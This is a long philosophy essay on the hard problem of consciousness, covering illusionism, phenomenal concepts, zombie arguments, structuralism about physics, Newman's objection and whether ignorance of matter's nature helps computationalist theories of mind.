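The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz offers a possible explanation in a post on his paper *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*. He thinks the brain uses statements about experience to revise its beliefs about the world in light of sensory input. In his view, these statements don't describe anything in objective reality, but a brain that gave them all zero probability could no longer revise its beliefs properly. We should therefore keep believing in experience even if we know that nothing in the world corresponds to it. A reader of the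 post objected that mathematical truths don't describe the physical world either, and asked why truths about experience should be any less genuine. One could accept Schwarz's explanation of why experience puzzles us and still hold that there are facts about experience.

Programmers can test such mechanisms by building them. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program around a theorem prover, partly based on Chalmers's early ideas about the meta-problem, and it produced simple statements with some of the structure of human reports about experience. Most people would deny that so simple a program is conscious. This suggests that a system can make such reports without having experiences, as illusionism requires. But anyone who identifies experience with self-modeling then has to say which self-models are sufficient for experience, and they can't determine that from the reports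 alone.

### Locating the gap in our concepts

Physicalists who accept that experience exists, and identify a toothache with a physical or computational state, can try to explain why we can't derive the feeling from a scientific description of that state by looking at how we think about it. We have both a scientific concept of the state and a phenomenal concept, which we use when we think of the pain as it feels. If features of phenomenal concepts explain this gap, the gap doesn't show that the feeling is anything beyond that state. Philosophers call this the phenomenal-concept strategy.

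Its defenders disagree about which features matter. Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts with the ability to recognize a kind of cactus without knowing anything else about it. Others compare them with the word "this", as in "this state". A third group thinks a phenomenal concept contains an example of the experience, as quotation marks contain a word. On any of these accounts, Mary acquires the phenomenal concept of seeing red only when she leaves her room.

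In 2007 Chalmers posed a dilemma about whichever feature of phenomenal concepts is supposed to explain our situation. If we can't explain this feature in physical terms, we have replaced one explanatory gap with another. If we can, Chalmers argues, the feature is too thin to explain our situation. The words "this state" don't describe what the state is like, so they can't account for what Mary seems to learn. Being able to recognize something without being able to describe it doesn't explain why we suspect it is beyond science either, since people who can recognize but not describe a cactus don't suspect that biology can't explain it.

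The same point applies to zombies. A zombie would share any feature that can be explained physically, yet we are supposed to know something about experience that a zombie doesn't. A defender of the strategy can reply that zombies are impossible if experience is a physical state, but this reply relies on the identity that the critic finds unintelligible.

Chalmers says his dilemma does not threaten illusionists who use the strategy. They deny that Mary learns any new fact, so they only have to explain why we think she does. A thinner feature might be enough for that. A computationalist who holds that experience is as it seems has to explain more.

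David Papineau, a physicalist who accepts that experience exists, agrees with Chalmers that explaining the intuitions is the key to the subject. But in his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he denies that the conceptual gap produces them. He had earlier blamed a fallacy. Thinking about pain as it feels can involve something like a faint image of pain, and thinking about neurons does not, so we wrongly conclude that the neurons leave the pain out. Sundstrom objected that we easily accept "pain is my brother's least favorite state", even though only half of that thought brings pain to mind. Papineau has replied, but the example suggests that something other than the difference between two ways of thinking makes experience seem nonphysical.

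### A proof that zombies are impossible

In a report from Utrecht University, the computer scientists Jiří Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Dissolving the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, claim to have bridged the explanatory gap with a functional account. Their model covers anything with sensors that processes information and acts, from thermostats and sunflowers to people. At each step, the agent's behavior depends on its present situation and its whole history:

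bₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ₊₁, i₀, i₁, …, iₜ)

Here s stands for the signals from the agent's sensors, b for its behavior, and each i for an earlier pair of signals and behavior. The sensors include internal ones, some of which register the agent's "moods". The model does not specify how the agent computes F.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call a property intrinsic to an agent if it holds at every stage of every run the agent could go through. For example, always giving way to traffic from the right might be intrinsic to some self-driving cars but not to others. They prove in a few lines that if a property is intrinsic to one agent and not to another, the two agents will behave differently in some circumstances. Every run of the first agent has the property and some run of the second lacks it, so the two agents can't have exactly the same runs.

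They then take the property to be experience and infer that zombies are incoherent, because a being without experience would eventually behave differently from one with it. The theorem is correct, but applying it to experience assumes that experience is a property of runs (sequences of signals and behavior). Anyone who finds zombies conceivable rejects this. The assumption also implies that a lookup table would have the same experiences as any person whose responses it reproduced. Kanai and Ma tightened their own standard to avoid this result.

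A second definition supports Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's claim to have explained how experience arises. They define an agent's subjective experience of an event as the impact that processing the event has on its internal structures and, indirectly, on what it does later. Any agent that learns from events has experiences in this sense. We can still ask why the impact feels like anything, which was the original question. Their central hypothesis is that experience emerges when an agent recognizes a familiar event and anticipates how it will continue. They support it with introspection, brain imaging and an analogy with language models. They acknowledge that their model solves the hard problem for human beings only to the extent that it captures the basics of human minds.

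They also do less than McDermott to explain why an agent would find its own experience puzzling. They stipulate that moods are private and that language can't express them, while McDermott derives the corresponding reports from the difference between signals that reach the robot's speech and signals that don't.

### How many people find experience puzzling

If a self-model that all humans share produces the problem intuitions, most people should have them, at least when asked the right questions. If only readers of Descartes have them, a cultural explanation would be more plausible than a computational one. The evidence that Chalmers collected in 2018 does not settle how common the intuitions are.

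The best figures come from a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014. In the target group, 36 percent judged zombies conceivable but not possible, and 16 percent judged them inconceivable. Another 23 percent evidently thought zombies possible, though Chalmers's 2018 footnote misprints this as "impossible". The remaining 25 percent were undecided or gave other answers. In the same survey, 56 percent endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27 percent rejected it. So 59 percent found zombies conceivable, more than twice the share who rejected physicalism. Many philosophers apparently find the zombie argument intuitively appealing without accepting its conclusion. But the survey asked for considered opinions, and people who have studied the arguments are a poor guide to what others find obvious.

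Experiments have mostly asked about related matters. In a study published in 2018, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people which phenomena are hard for science to explain. People rated phenomena as relatively hard when they involved subjective experience or something that only the person concerned can know directly. This is close to the intuition that experience is hard to explain, but people can think something is hard for science without thinking that no physical account could succeed.

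In 2010, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They inferred that most people have no single concept of experience that covers both, and so have no general hard problem. Chalmers replies that "see" can mean detecting and responding to something, whereas "pain" more readily suggests a feeling. On his interpretation, people may find particular experiences puzzling without having a general concept of experience.

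Chalmers knew of no experiments at the time that tested whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable or think that Mary learns something. He predicted that more people would share the intuition about Mary than the one about zombies. A complete solution would also have to explain why some people reject all of these intuitions. They may be initially inclined to accept them but have other beliefs that outweigh the inclination, or they may never have had the inclination, and a survey of opinions can't easily distinguish the two.

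### Whether seeming to be in pain is being in pain

Many critics think illusionism contradicts itself. A mirage can look like water when there is no water, but if someone's tooth seems to hurt, then it does hurt. Kammerer traces the objection to the way we ordinarily think of illusions. We suppose an illusion of water affects us just as real water would, except that the water is missing. An illusion of pain would then have to affect us just as pain does, so it would have to hurt.

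The objection that illusionism contradicts itself depends on an ambiguity in "seems". To say that someone's tooth seems to hurt may mean that they have a painful experience, which a strong illusionist denies, or that they represent themselves as having one and judge that they do. Nobody has shown that a system must have the experience to do the latter. McDermott's robot represents green as an indescribable quality, and nothing in the description of its filters and comparator assumes that it has experiences. Illusionism therefore seems consistent. Chalmers agrees that illusionists can define illusion in a way that avoids the contradiction, and notes that people are just as reluctant to accept that they have no experiences when nobody mentions illusions.

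A critic can give up the charge of contradiction and say that she simply knows that her tooth hurts, with more certainty than she could have about any theory of self-models. Illusionists respond with what philosophers call a debunking argument:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about experience that is independent of experience.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about experience are not justified.

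The second premise rests on the idea that such beliefs could be true only by luck. Frankish asks what could justify our confidence in experience once we have explained away all our intuitions about it, and he expects any answer to require extravagant metaphysics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, makes a similar point about Chalmers. Yudkowsky argues that if we could remove experience from the world and leave every atom moving as before, Chalmers's talk about the redness of red would need a separate physical explanation.

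Chalmers answers that direct acquaintance with experience justifies our beliefs about it, whatever causes those beliefs. Joseph Levine also thinks acquaintance is central, but he admits in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) that his favored view leaves it unclear how acquaintance with the contents of experience can supply data for a theory.

Another of Chalmers's replies seems stronger. An explanation can omit something that helps produce what it explains. We can explain what a person does by describing the program that her brain runs, without mentioning the neurons that run it. Experience might likewise be among the causes that a computational explanation describes in other terms. A complete computational account of why people say that their teeth hurt would then be correct without showing that it had left nothing out. McDermott infers from a full explanation of our belief in felt qualities that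 there is nothing else to explain. That inference needs the further premise that the explanation has left nothing out, and his robot example does not establish that premise.

Computationalists who reject illusionism can still use the meta-problem to challenge biological theories of consciousness. Chalmers argues that whatever gives rise to experience should also play a central part in explaining what people say about it. If experience required living cells, a silicon copy of a person would have no experience, yet it would complain about the hard problem in the same words. Living cells would then not be essential to explaining the complaint. Chalmers regards this as a challenge to biological theories, not a refutation, because their defenders can say that living tissue causes the reports in humans even if something else could cause them in a copy.

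Strong illusionism gives the computationalist a way to close the gap, but it also changes what computationalism claims. If pain has no felt quality, the computation explains only the groaning, the urge to make it stop, and the belief that there is something more. The essay on Reducing Suffering accepts that, on views like this, asking whether a digital mind is really conscious is like asking whether a rock that picnickers eat on is really a table. Once we know everything the system does, we only have to decide whether to call it conscious.

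## What physics says about matter and what it leaves unsaid

Computationalists who reject illusionism still have to explain why a system running the right computation should feel pain. Some reply that physicists also face a hard problem, that of explaining what matter is in itself. In the Nautilus article *Is Matter Conscious?*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch compares the mathematical structure that physicists describe to the software of the universe, and argues that we cannot observe the hardware.

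"Matter is unexplained" may also mean that nobody can say exactly what the word "physical" covers, or that nobody knows why there is any matter. These are separate questions. If someone discovered why there are electrons, we might still not know what an electron is in itself, and a definition of "physical" would explain neither.

### From Leibniz to Eddington

René Descartes thought that matter was just extension, meaning that to be a body was to take up space in three dimensions. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected that this left out whatever takes up the space. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* explains, he argued that a body's extension consists in relations among its many parts, which exist next to one another at the same time. The extension of each part consists in relations among smaller parts, without end. Leibniz thought that nothing real could consist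 of relations alone, so there had to be something with a nature of its own, which he connected with a "primitive force" in mind-like substances called monads.

In 1690 John Locke proposed solidity, which he described as whatever keeps two bodies apart when they move toward each other, to explain why bodies are impenetrable and how they differ from empty space. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that we have no clear idea of solidity. Philosophers of his time held that colors, sounds and smells exist only in the mind, and that bodies have only properties such as extension, motion and solidity. Hume replied that we can't conceive of motion without a body that moves, or of an extended body without thinking of its parts as colored or solid. His opponents had ruled out color, so their idea of body depended on solidity. But two bodies are solid if neither gives way to the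 other however hard something pushes them together, and we still need to know what the two bodies are. Hume saw no way to say this without going back to extension or motion, which depend on solidity, so he concluded that these philosophers had no satisfactory idea of matter.

Immanuel Kant agreed that everything we know about matter consists of relations. He thought that things as they are in themselves must have further properties, but that we can know hardly anything about them.

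Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington returned to the subject in the 1920s. Russell held that the equations of physics describe abstract properties of changes but leave open what changes. Eddington gave the example of an exam question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hill. The elephant's mass, two tons, is a reading on a weighing machine, and the slope, 60 degrees, is a reading on a protractor. The answer, the time the elephant takes to reach the bottom, is a reading on a watch. The calculation connects these readings and uses nothing else about the elephant. Eddington thought that physicists know atoms only through such readings, although their Victorian predecessors had pictured atoms as tiny billiard balls. He suggested that consciousness gives us a clue to what lies behind the readings, an idea that Russellian monists have developed.

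Structuralism about physics is the general claim that physics, at least in its current form, describes how things are arranged in space and time and how the arrangement changes, but not what underlies this.

### Mass and the Game of Life

Mass is a good test of the claim, because it seems to be a plain fact about an object. Suppose that a spring pushes two carts apart on a smooth track. While it does so, the first cart accelerates at 2 meters per second squared and the second at 1. According to Newton's laws, the ratio of the masses is the inverse of the ratio of the accelerations:

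m₁ / m₂ = a₂ / a₁ = 1/2

The first cart therefore has half the mass of the second. If we choose one cart as the unit, we can measure the mass of other objects in the same way. We learn from this measurement how much an object resists acceleration compared with other objects, but not what it is about the object that resists. Chalmers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that specifying mass ultimately comes down to specifying a propensity to accelerate under certain forces. Asking what a force is doesn't help much, since a force is what accelerates masses. Charge is likewise a disposition to attract some things and repel others. Physicists now attribute the electron's mass to its interaction with the Higgs field, but this too is about how the electron behaves toward something else.

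The dispositions of everyday objects usually have a basis. A ball tends to roll when pushed because it is round. Philosophers who believe in quiddities, the basic properties that make up the intrinsic nature of matter, think mass and charge must have a basis too.

A world with much simpler physics makes the problem easier to see. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, every cell of a grid is either on or off and has eight neighbors. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbors are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbors are on. All other cells are off at the next step. If three cells in a row are on and nothing else is, the rules turn the row into a column:

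| Cell | Neighbors that are on | Now | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end of the row | 1 | On | Off |
| Middle of the row | 2 | On | On |
| Right end of the row | 1 | On | Off |
| Directly above the middle | 3 | Off | On |
| Directly below the middle | 3 | Off | On |

Every other cell has at most two on neighbors and stays off. One step later, the column becomes a row again.

We can play Life with lamps, with black and white squares, or with coins that show heads or tails, and the row will turn into a column every time. The two states can't exchange roles, because the rules treat them differently: an on cell surrounded by off cells turns off, but an off cell surrounded by on cells does not turn on. Yet the rules don't specify what it is for a cell to be on. Block's table for the odd-and-even machine similarly leaves open what S1 is.

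When Life is run with lamps or coins, we can see what "on" is. In *A Place for Consciousness* (2004), the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg considers a world where the rules of Life are the only physics. If scientists could exist there, as enormous patterns of cells, they might discover the rules by experiment. But their instruments would also be patterns of cells, and would give the same readings whatever "on" was. If Russell was right, we are in the same position with electrons.

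### The shape of a ball

Physicists do seem to describe some properties that things have in themselves. A ball would still be round if nothing else existed, so its shape isn't a relation to other objects. The philosopher Derk Pereboom answers this objection with a distinction that goes back to Leibniz and Kant. A property that an object has in itself is relatively intrinsic if the object has it because of relations, including relations among the object's parts, and absolutely intrinsic if no such relations account for it. A ball is round because all the points on its surface are the same distance from its center, so its shape is only relatively intrinsic. Structuralists about physics can accept that physicists describe shapes and sizes, and claim only that physicists describe no absolutely intrinsic properties.

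An electron is a harder case because, as far as physicists know, it has no parts, so relations among its parts can't account for its mass. Unless that mass depends on the electron's relations to other things, it is absolutely intrinsic. Physicists have a word for mass and can measure it. The philosopher John Hawthorne asks why a theory that refers to such a property could not also give us substantial information about it.

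One answer is that people can refer to something by its effects without knowing what it is. Detectives can talk about whoever stole a painting before they know who it was. The word "mass" may refer to an absolutely intrinsic property in this way, while the equations describe only what the property does. But detectives can hope to identify the thief, whereas physicists have only effects to go on. The encyclopedia also mentions the answer that physical theory is neutral on whether there is any such property. On either answer, we don't learn from the equations what mass is apart from its effects. Some philosophers, including Daniel Stoljar, doubt that anyone has distinguished structural from other properties well enough to support this conclusion.

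David Lewis argued in *Ramseyan Humility* that our ignorance of matter's basic properties is permanent. If one basic property underlies negative charge, a different property could have played the same role, and every experiment would have turned out the same. We therefore can't find out by experiment which property actually plays that role. Lewis wasn't troubled by this, because he saw no reason to assume that we could know everything. His argument assumes that a basic property has a nature, or quiddity, beyond the role it plays, which some philosophers deny.

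### Newman's three objects

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell went further than most structuralists do now. He held that we can infer only the structure of things we don't perceive, and that we can express this structure in purely logical terms. The mathematician Max Newman showed that, on this view, we would know almost nothing about those things.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, began by defining sameness of structure. Suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, because we can pair people with dots so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. Sameness of structure doesn't require the people to resemble the dots or knowing someone to resemble a line.

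Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, describe a structure with three objects that is convenient for seeing what goes wrong. Three people of different heights have this structure under the relation "taller than", three books at different prices have it under "more expensive than", and three suitcases of different weights have it under "heavier than". Now consider a spoon, a cat and the Moon. We can define a relation R among them by listing pairs:

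| Relation | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taller than | Ann, Bob | Bob, Carl | Ann, Carl |
| R | Spoon, cat | Cat, Moon | Spoon, Moon |

R has the same structure as "taller than", although all we needed to know about the spoon, the cat and the Moon was that there are three of them. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself. A relation may include or omit each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among the three. Six of these have the structure in the table, one for each order in which we could list the objects. No relation between just two objects has this structure. So if we know only that some relation gives a collection this structure, all we know about the collection is that it has three members.

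The same method works for a collection of any size and a structure of any complexity. If Russell was right that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, then we know only that some relation or other gives it that structure, which is true of any world with the right number of things in it. According to Frigg and Votsis, Russell accepted the point in a letter to Newman, but said he had been assuming more than structure, for example that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes.

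Later philosophers found the same problem in a more sophisticated version of Russell's view. Frank Ramsey had shown how to replace a theory's terms for unobservable things with variables, as Block did with the mental words in his definition of pain. Frigg and Votsis illustrate this with the law that if a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Ramsey's method turns the law into the claim that there are properties X and Y such that, if anything has both, a counter clicks. That claim is true even if there is no radium, because we can choose an X that nothing has. A complete theory would include further claims that rule out such an easy choice, but the resulting sentence would still be true whenever some model of the theory matches all the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable things.

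Newman paired objects as he liked, much as Putnam grouped the states of the rock. Chalmers answered Putnam by requiring reliable causal connections, and Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi propose answering Newman in a similar way, by expressing physical theories with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". The list that defines R does not make it a law that anything happens to the Moon when something happens to the cat. Frigg and Votsis reply that it is unclear how to justify taking phrases like "it is physically necessary that" as basic. Lewis suggested counting only natural relations, but then we need a way to identify them, which may have to draw on more than structure. Newman himself considered counting only "real" relations, but decided that this would mean treating importance as a property that nobody could analyze.

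So structuralists about physics have to mean that physics describes particular relations, such as distance in space and time and the dependence of one event on another by law. They can't mean that it tells us only that some relation has a certain abstract structure. Block's definition of pain also names a particular relation, since it keeps the word "causes".

This makes the hard problem of matter a little less sweeping than Russell's version. We know that masses affect accelerations, which is more than a fact about abstract structure. Some philosophers think a causal power is itself the kind of property that underlies behavior, so that an electron's power to attract protons is part of what an electron is. Others will say this only names what we wanted to understand, much as Hume thought "solidity" did.

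### If structure is all there is

The problem disappears if there is nothing beyond structure for physicists to leave out. James Ladyman and Don Ross defend such a view, called ontic structural realism, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). It grew out of a more cautious view that John Worrall proposed in 1989. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel had explained light as a vibration in a solid ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field did away with the solid ether but kept Fresnel's equations unchanged. Worrall concluded that we should believe what successful theories imply about structure and withhold judgment about the nature of the things that have it. In 1998 Ladyman went further and proposed that the world fundamentally consists of structure.

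Ladyman and Ross use "structure" to mean the pattern of laws and dependencies that determines what would happen in different circumstances, not a set of pairs like the ones that define R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports that they argue Newman's problem therefore doesn't arise for them.

Their best evidence comes from quantum mechanics. Two electrons can be in the singlet state, in which their spins are opposite in whatever direction we measure, although neither electron has a definite spin of its own. This relation does not follow from any properties the electrons have separately, which counts against Leibniz's view that every relation rests on the intrinsic properties of the things it relates. The philosopher Simon Saunders adds that the relation accounts for there being two electrons. They may share all their other properties, but no electron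 can have a spin opposite to its own, so if the relation holds there must be more than one.

The most common objection is that relations need things to relate. If one thing is larger than another, there must be two things. Russell himself had made a stronger demand in 1903, when he discussed the idea that numbers are nothing but positions in a series. He replied that if numbers are anything at all, they must be something in themselves, and differ from other things as colors differ from sounds.

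Ontic structural realists reply, first, that we can think about the relation "larger than" without thinking of any particular things that stand in it. But this makes it difficult to say how a physical structure differs from a mathematical one, and Bas van Fraassen objects that the view removes the difference. They also reply that whatever seems to be a thing may turn out to be a further structure, without end. An atom is a structure of electrons and a nucleus, and a proton is a structure of quarks. McKenzie (2017), in *Ontic Structural Realism*, considers this arguably coherent but sees no current empirical reason to believe that the series never ends. Some ontic structural realists accept that there are objects but regard them as points where relations meet.

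Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam concede more to the critics. On their moderate version, relations require things, and neither is more basic than the other, but the things have no properties beyond the relations they stand in. Since this version already accepts that relations need things to relate, a critic who wants to refute it has to show that whatever stands in a relation must also have an intrinsic nature. Leibniz assumed this, and Russell asserted it about numbers, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "relation".

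In the world whose physics is Life, Esfeld and Lam's view would be that being on is nothing more than behaving as on cells do. The rules as a whole distinguish on from off, so this isn't circular in a way that leaves the two states undefined. Chalmers still thinks a world of pure structure would seem to lack any substance or qualities, and many people share his reaction. That reaction may be unreliable, because we are used to games of Life on screens and tables, where there is always more to find out about an on cell. This gives us little idea of what to expect in a world where there is nothing more to find out. Frank Jackson, who sees the choice in a similar way, thinks we know almost nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world. We could avoid this conclusion by identifying the nature of things with their relations, but he thinks what stands in those relations would then be a mystery.

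McKenzie argues that, on present physics, structuralists can't show that structure is more basic than particles. Physicists classify particles by mass, charge and amount of spin, which most philosophers regard as intrinsic properties. Structuralists have tried to derive these kinds of particle from the symmetries of the laws, meaning the transformations that leave the form of the laws unchanged. The symmetries of the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, considerably narrow down the possible combinations of particles, but they don't determine which one exists. McKenzie thinks structuralists might do better to deny that mass and charge are intrinsic, though that would not make the symmetries fundamental.

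This is a problem for the claim that structure comes first, but it doesn't show that particles have a hidden nature. McKenzie notes that people who disagree about whether objects or structures come first can agree about all the laws, particles and relations. Similarly, Lewis and Ladyman could accept the same equations and disagree about whether quiddities lie behind them. The hard problem of matter therefore depends on the philosophical premise that matter has a nature beyond its structure and behavior. The premise is plausible, but physicists have not discovered it, and someone who rejects it has no reason to think that physics leaves out the nature of matter.

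### What the word "physical" covers

Physicalists need to say what they mean by "physical". The natural way is to refer to physics, but this leads to a problem known as Hempel's dilemma, after the philosopher Carl Hempel. If "physical" means whatever current physics describes, then physicalism is almost certainly false, because current physics is incomplete and probably wrong in places. Physicists have not combined general relativity with quantum theory, and they don't know what dark matter consists of. If dark matter turned out to be a new kind of particle, it would be nonphysical by this definition, which is absurd. If "physical" instead means whatever a finished physics would describe, nobody knows what physicalism claims. Future physicists might add experience to basic quantities such as mass and charge, and Chalmers's view that experience is fundamental would then count as physicalism.

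Andrew Melnyk defines physicalism by current physics. He argues that physicalists can treat their view as scientists treat their best theories, preferring it to its rivals while expecting it to be corrected eventually. This makes physicalism a definite claim, but one that its own supporters think is probably false as it stands. Lewis instead appealed to a physics that improves on ours but remains recognizably similar to it. This would exclude a physics that included experience, though it is hard to say how much similarity is enough.

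Stoljar distinguishes two conceptions of the physical. On the first, a property is physical if physical theory describes it. On the second, a property is physical if we need it for a complete account of ordinary physical objects such as rocks and planets. If rocks have quiddities, then quiddities are physical in the second sense, even if no theory ever describes them. The second definition doesn't depend on what physicists know, but it may include too much. If the complete account of a rock turned out to involve simple experiences in its particles, those experiences would be physical too.

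Noam Chomsky thinks that no definition will help, because scientists gave up any definite notion of body more than three hundred years ago. Descartes held that bodies were extended and affected each other only by contact, like the parts of a clock, so he could ask whether a mind was a body and answer that it was not. Newton then showed that the Sun and the planets attract one another across empty space. He thought it absurd that they could do so without anything in between, but he could not supply a mechanism, and physicists gradually stopped asking for one. Since then, in Chomsky's view, "physical" has meant whatever the best theories require, including fields and curved space-time. Chomsky concludes that Newton overturned Descartes' account of body and left his account of mind untouched, contrary to the usual view that modern science got rid of the immaterial mind, the "ghost in the machine".

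Chomsky concludes that we can't even state the mind-body problem until someone says what a body is. He thinks researchers can only develop the best theories of the mind they can and look for ways to connect them with the rest of science. He compares this with nineteenth-century chemistry, which had successful theories of how elements combine that physicists could not explain. The two subjects came together only after quantum mechanics changed physics. Galen Strawson also uses our ignorance of matter to question the usual contrast between the physical and the experiential.

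Chomsky's history gives us a good reason not to assume that we know what physics could include. It does less to dissolve the hard problem. Fields and curved space-time would have surprised Descartes, but a theory of either still describes how quantities vary and depend on one another. The argument that a computational account leaves out experience is about structure and function and doesn't mention bodies, so it is still clear even though nobody can define a body.

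Barbara Montero reached a related conclusion in *The Body Problem* (1999). Since nobody can say what the physical is, she proposed that philosophers stop asking whether the mind is physical and ask instead whether the mental is fundamentally non-mental. If a toothache consists in the activity of things that have no mental properties, the answer is yes for toothaches, whatever those things are. If some mental property is a basic feature of the world, the answer is no. We can understand this question without knowing what a finished physics would contain. The discovery of a new kind of dark matter particle would not count against a yes, while a physics that listed experience next to charge would clearly make the answer no, which is the answer physicalists reject.

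Montero's question assumes that we can tell what is mental, which is not always easy. Some philosophers propose that matter has "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences but can make up experiences when suitably arranged. By her criterion, this view belongs with ordinary physicalism, although many physicalists would find it strange. So would a view that included a fundamental life force with no mental properties. The question also seems to assume that there is a lowest level of reality. If matter divides without end, we have to ask instead whether everything below some level is non-mental. The question is still clear in the cases that matter most here, but a non-mental world need not be one that every physicalist would recognize as physical.

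Computationalists can answer Montero's question, whether experience is fundamentally non-mental, without settling what "physical" means. Their answer is yes if they hold that an experience consists in a computation carried out by things with no basic mental properties, and no if they follow Chalmers and hold that a basic law connects the computation to the experience.

### Why there is any matter

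Leibniz asked in 1714 why there is something rather than nothing. Physicists can investigate the narrower question of why the early universe came to contain slightly more matter than antimatter, so that some matter was left after the two destroyed each other. They have not yet answered it, and an answer would begin from earlier fields and the laws that governed them, so we could still ask why those existed. Some philosophers think the series of explanations must end in something that could not have failed to exist, while others think it ends in a fact that has no explanation. Either answer would apply equally to brains, computers and rocks, so it would not help anyone decide which of them have experiences.

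## Whether the puzzle about matter excuses the computationalist

Nobody can say why there is any matter, and many philosophers think that nobody knows what matter is in itself. A computationalist can use this in three ways to answer the objection that no program explains an experience such as a toothache. The argument from parity is that every theory leaves something unexplained. The argument from ignorance is that we know too little about matter to rule out that experience is material. The argument from misplacement is that the real mystery is matter, because we know what experience is simply by having it.

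### Parity

The parity argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Physicists leave some things unexplained, such as their basic laws and the existence of matter.
2. Nobody rejects physics for this reason.
3. So a theory can leave something unexplained and still deserve acceptance.
4. The hard problem shows only that computationalists leave something unexplained.
5. So the hard problem is no reason to reject computationalism.

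Fodor gives the best support for it in *Headaches have themselves*, a review of a book by Galen Strawson. Laws about molecules explain why some things are liquid, laws about atoms explain those laws, and laws about smaller particles explain the laws about atoms. The series ends with laws about the smallest things, or perhaps about space-time, and nothing explains why those hold. Fodor suggests that there may also be basic laws about large things. It might be a basic law that neurons connected in a certain way form a conscious subject, and then nobody could explain why they do. A computationalist can make the same suggestion about anything that runs a certain program.

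Fodor admits this would be shocking, since the idea that basic laws concern the smallest things has been central to the scientific world-view from the start. But he sees nothing incoherent in giving it up.

The fourth step is the weak one. Physicists don't offer their theories as explanations of why there is matter, but computationalists do offer theirs as an account of the mind, including experience. Every explanation has to stop somewhere, but an account of the tides that took the tides as basic would be a bad one. This objection applies to computationalists who think the program explains a toothache. Those who claim only that the program is sufficient for a toothache do not claim to explain it, so they hardly need the excuse that matter is unexplained too.

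*Should we expect to feel as if we understand consciousness?* (1996) makes a different argument from parity. It claims that we feel we understand how one state of affairs arises from another only because we deceive ourselves into thinking we have found a special kind of causal link. The relation between mind and body may be too unusual for this self-deception to work, so even a correct theory of consciousness might never feel satisfying. That is a good reason not to trust the feeling. But Levine's complaint was that we cannot derive pain from a description of the nervous system, the way a chemist can derive the boiling of water, and this would be true however satisfied anyone felt.

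### Differences between the two puzzles

Parity also requires the two puzzles to be of the same kind. Anyone who has had a toothache knows that consciousness needs explaining, but the claim that matter has an intrinsic nature is a philosophical theory. In *Moving forward on the problem of consciousness*, his 1997 reply to commentators, Chalmers points out that we observe only the structure and function of external objects. We have no reason to postulate further properties unless they help to explain these, so he thinks that objects present no analogue of the hard problem. Conscious Entities' *The Hard Problem of physics*, a blog post about Mørch's article, defends the simpler view that things are made up of their properties and have no inner essence. The biologist Jerry Coyne went further in Why Evolution Is True's *An unenlightening disquisition on consciousness* (2016), writing that the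 question of what matter is, as Strawson asks it, seems meaningless.

In an essay in the London Review of Books, Strawson answers that something concrete must have the structure physicists describe. Structural realists can deny this without giving up anything they have observed, whereas strong illusionists, who deny that there are experiences, have to give up something that seems as evident as anything could be. So a computationalist can't rely on the hidden nature of matter to persuade a critic who doesn't believe it has one. She can still point to the existence of matter and the basic laws, which everybody has to take as given.

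The critic can also reply that physicists explain a great deal about matter. The numbers of protons, neutrons and electrons account for the periodic table, as Coyne notes, and larger-scale physical facts generally seem to follow from smaller-scale ones. But nobody has derived an experience from anything in this way.

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, denies that there is a contrast. He asks whether the existence of a water molecule really follows from the existence of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, suitably bonded. Some philosophers, known as mereological nihilists, believe that atoms never compose anything, so that there are atoms but no molecules. Their view is consistent, so the facts about the atoms do not logically guarantee a molecule. And if the atoms do compose something, we need a further principle to tell us what it is like. For all that the bare theory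 of parts and wholes implies, Schaffer remarks, it could be a cabbage. Even mass needs a principle of this kind. In Newtonian mechanics it is that masses add up:

m(H₂O) = m(H) + m(H) + m(O)

A water molecule has a mass of about 18 units, because each of its two hydrogen atoms has a mass of about 1 and its oxygen atom has a mass of about 16. Schaffer describes a theory he calls zeroism, on which composite objects have no mass or location while their atoms behave exactly as usual. He doesn't believe it, but he finds no contradiction in it. In special relativity, masses do not simply add up.

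Chalmers imagined a device, the cosmoscope, that would let an ideal mind watch everything the particles do and so see the facts about larger things. Schaffer replies that the view would be the same whether or not the atoms composed a molecule. He concludes that explanatory gaps are everywhere and that metaphysical principles bridge them, for experience as for water.

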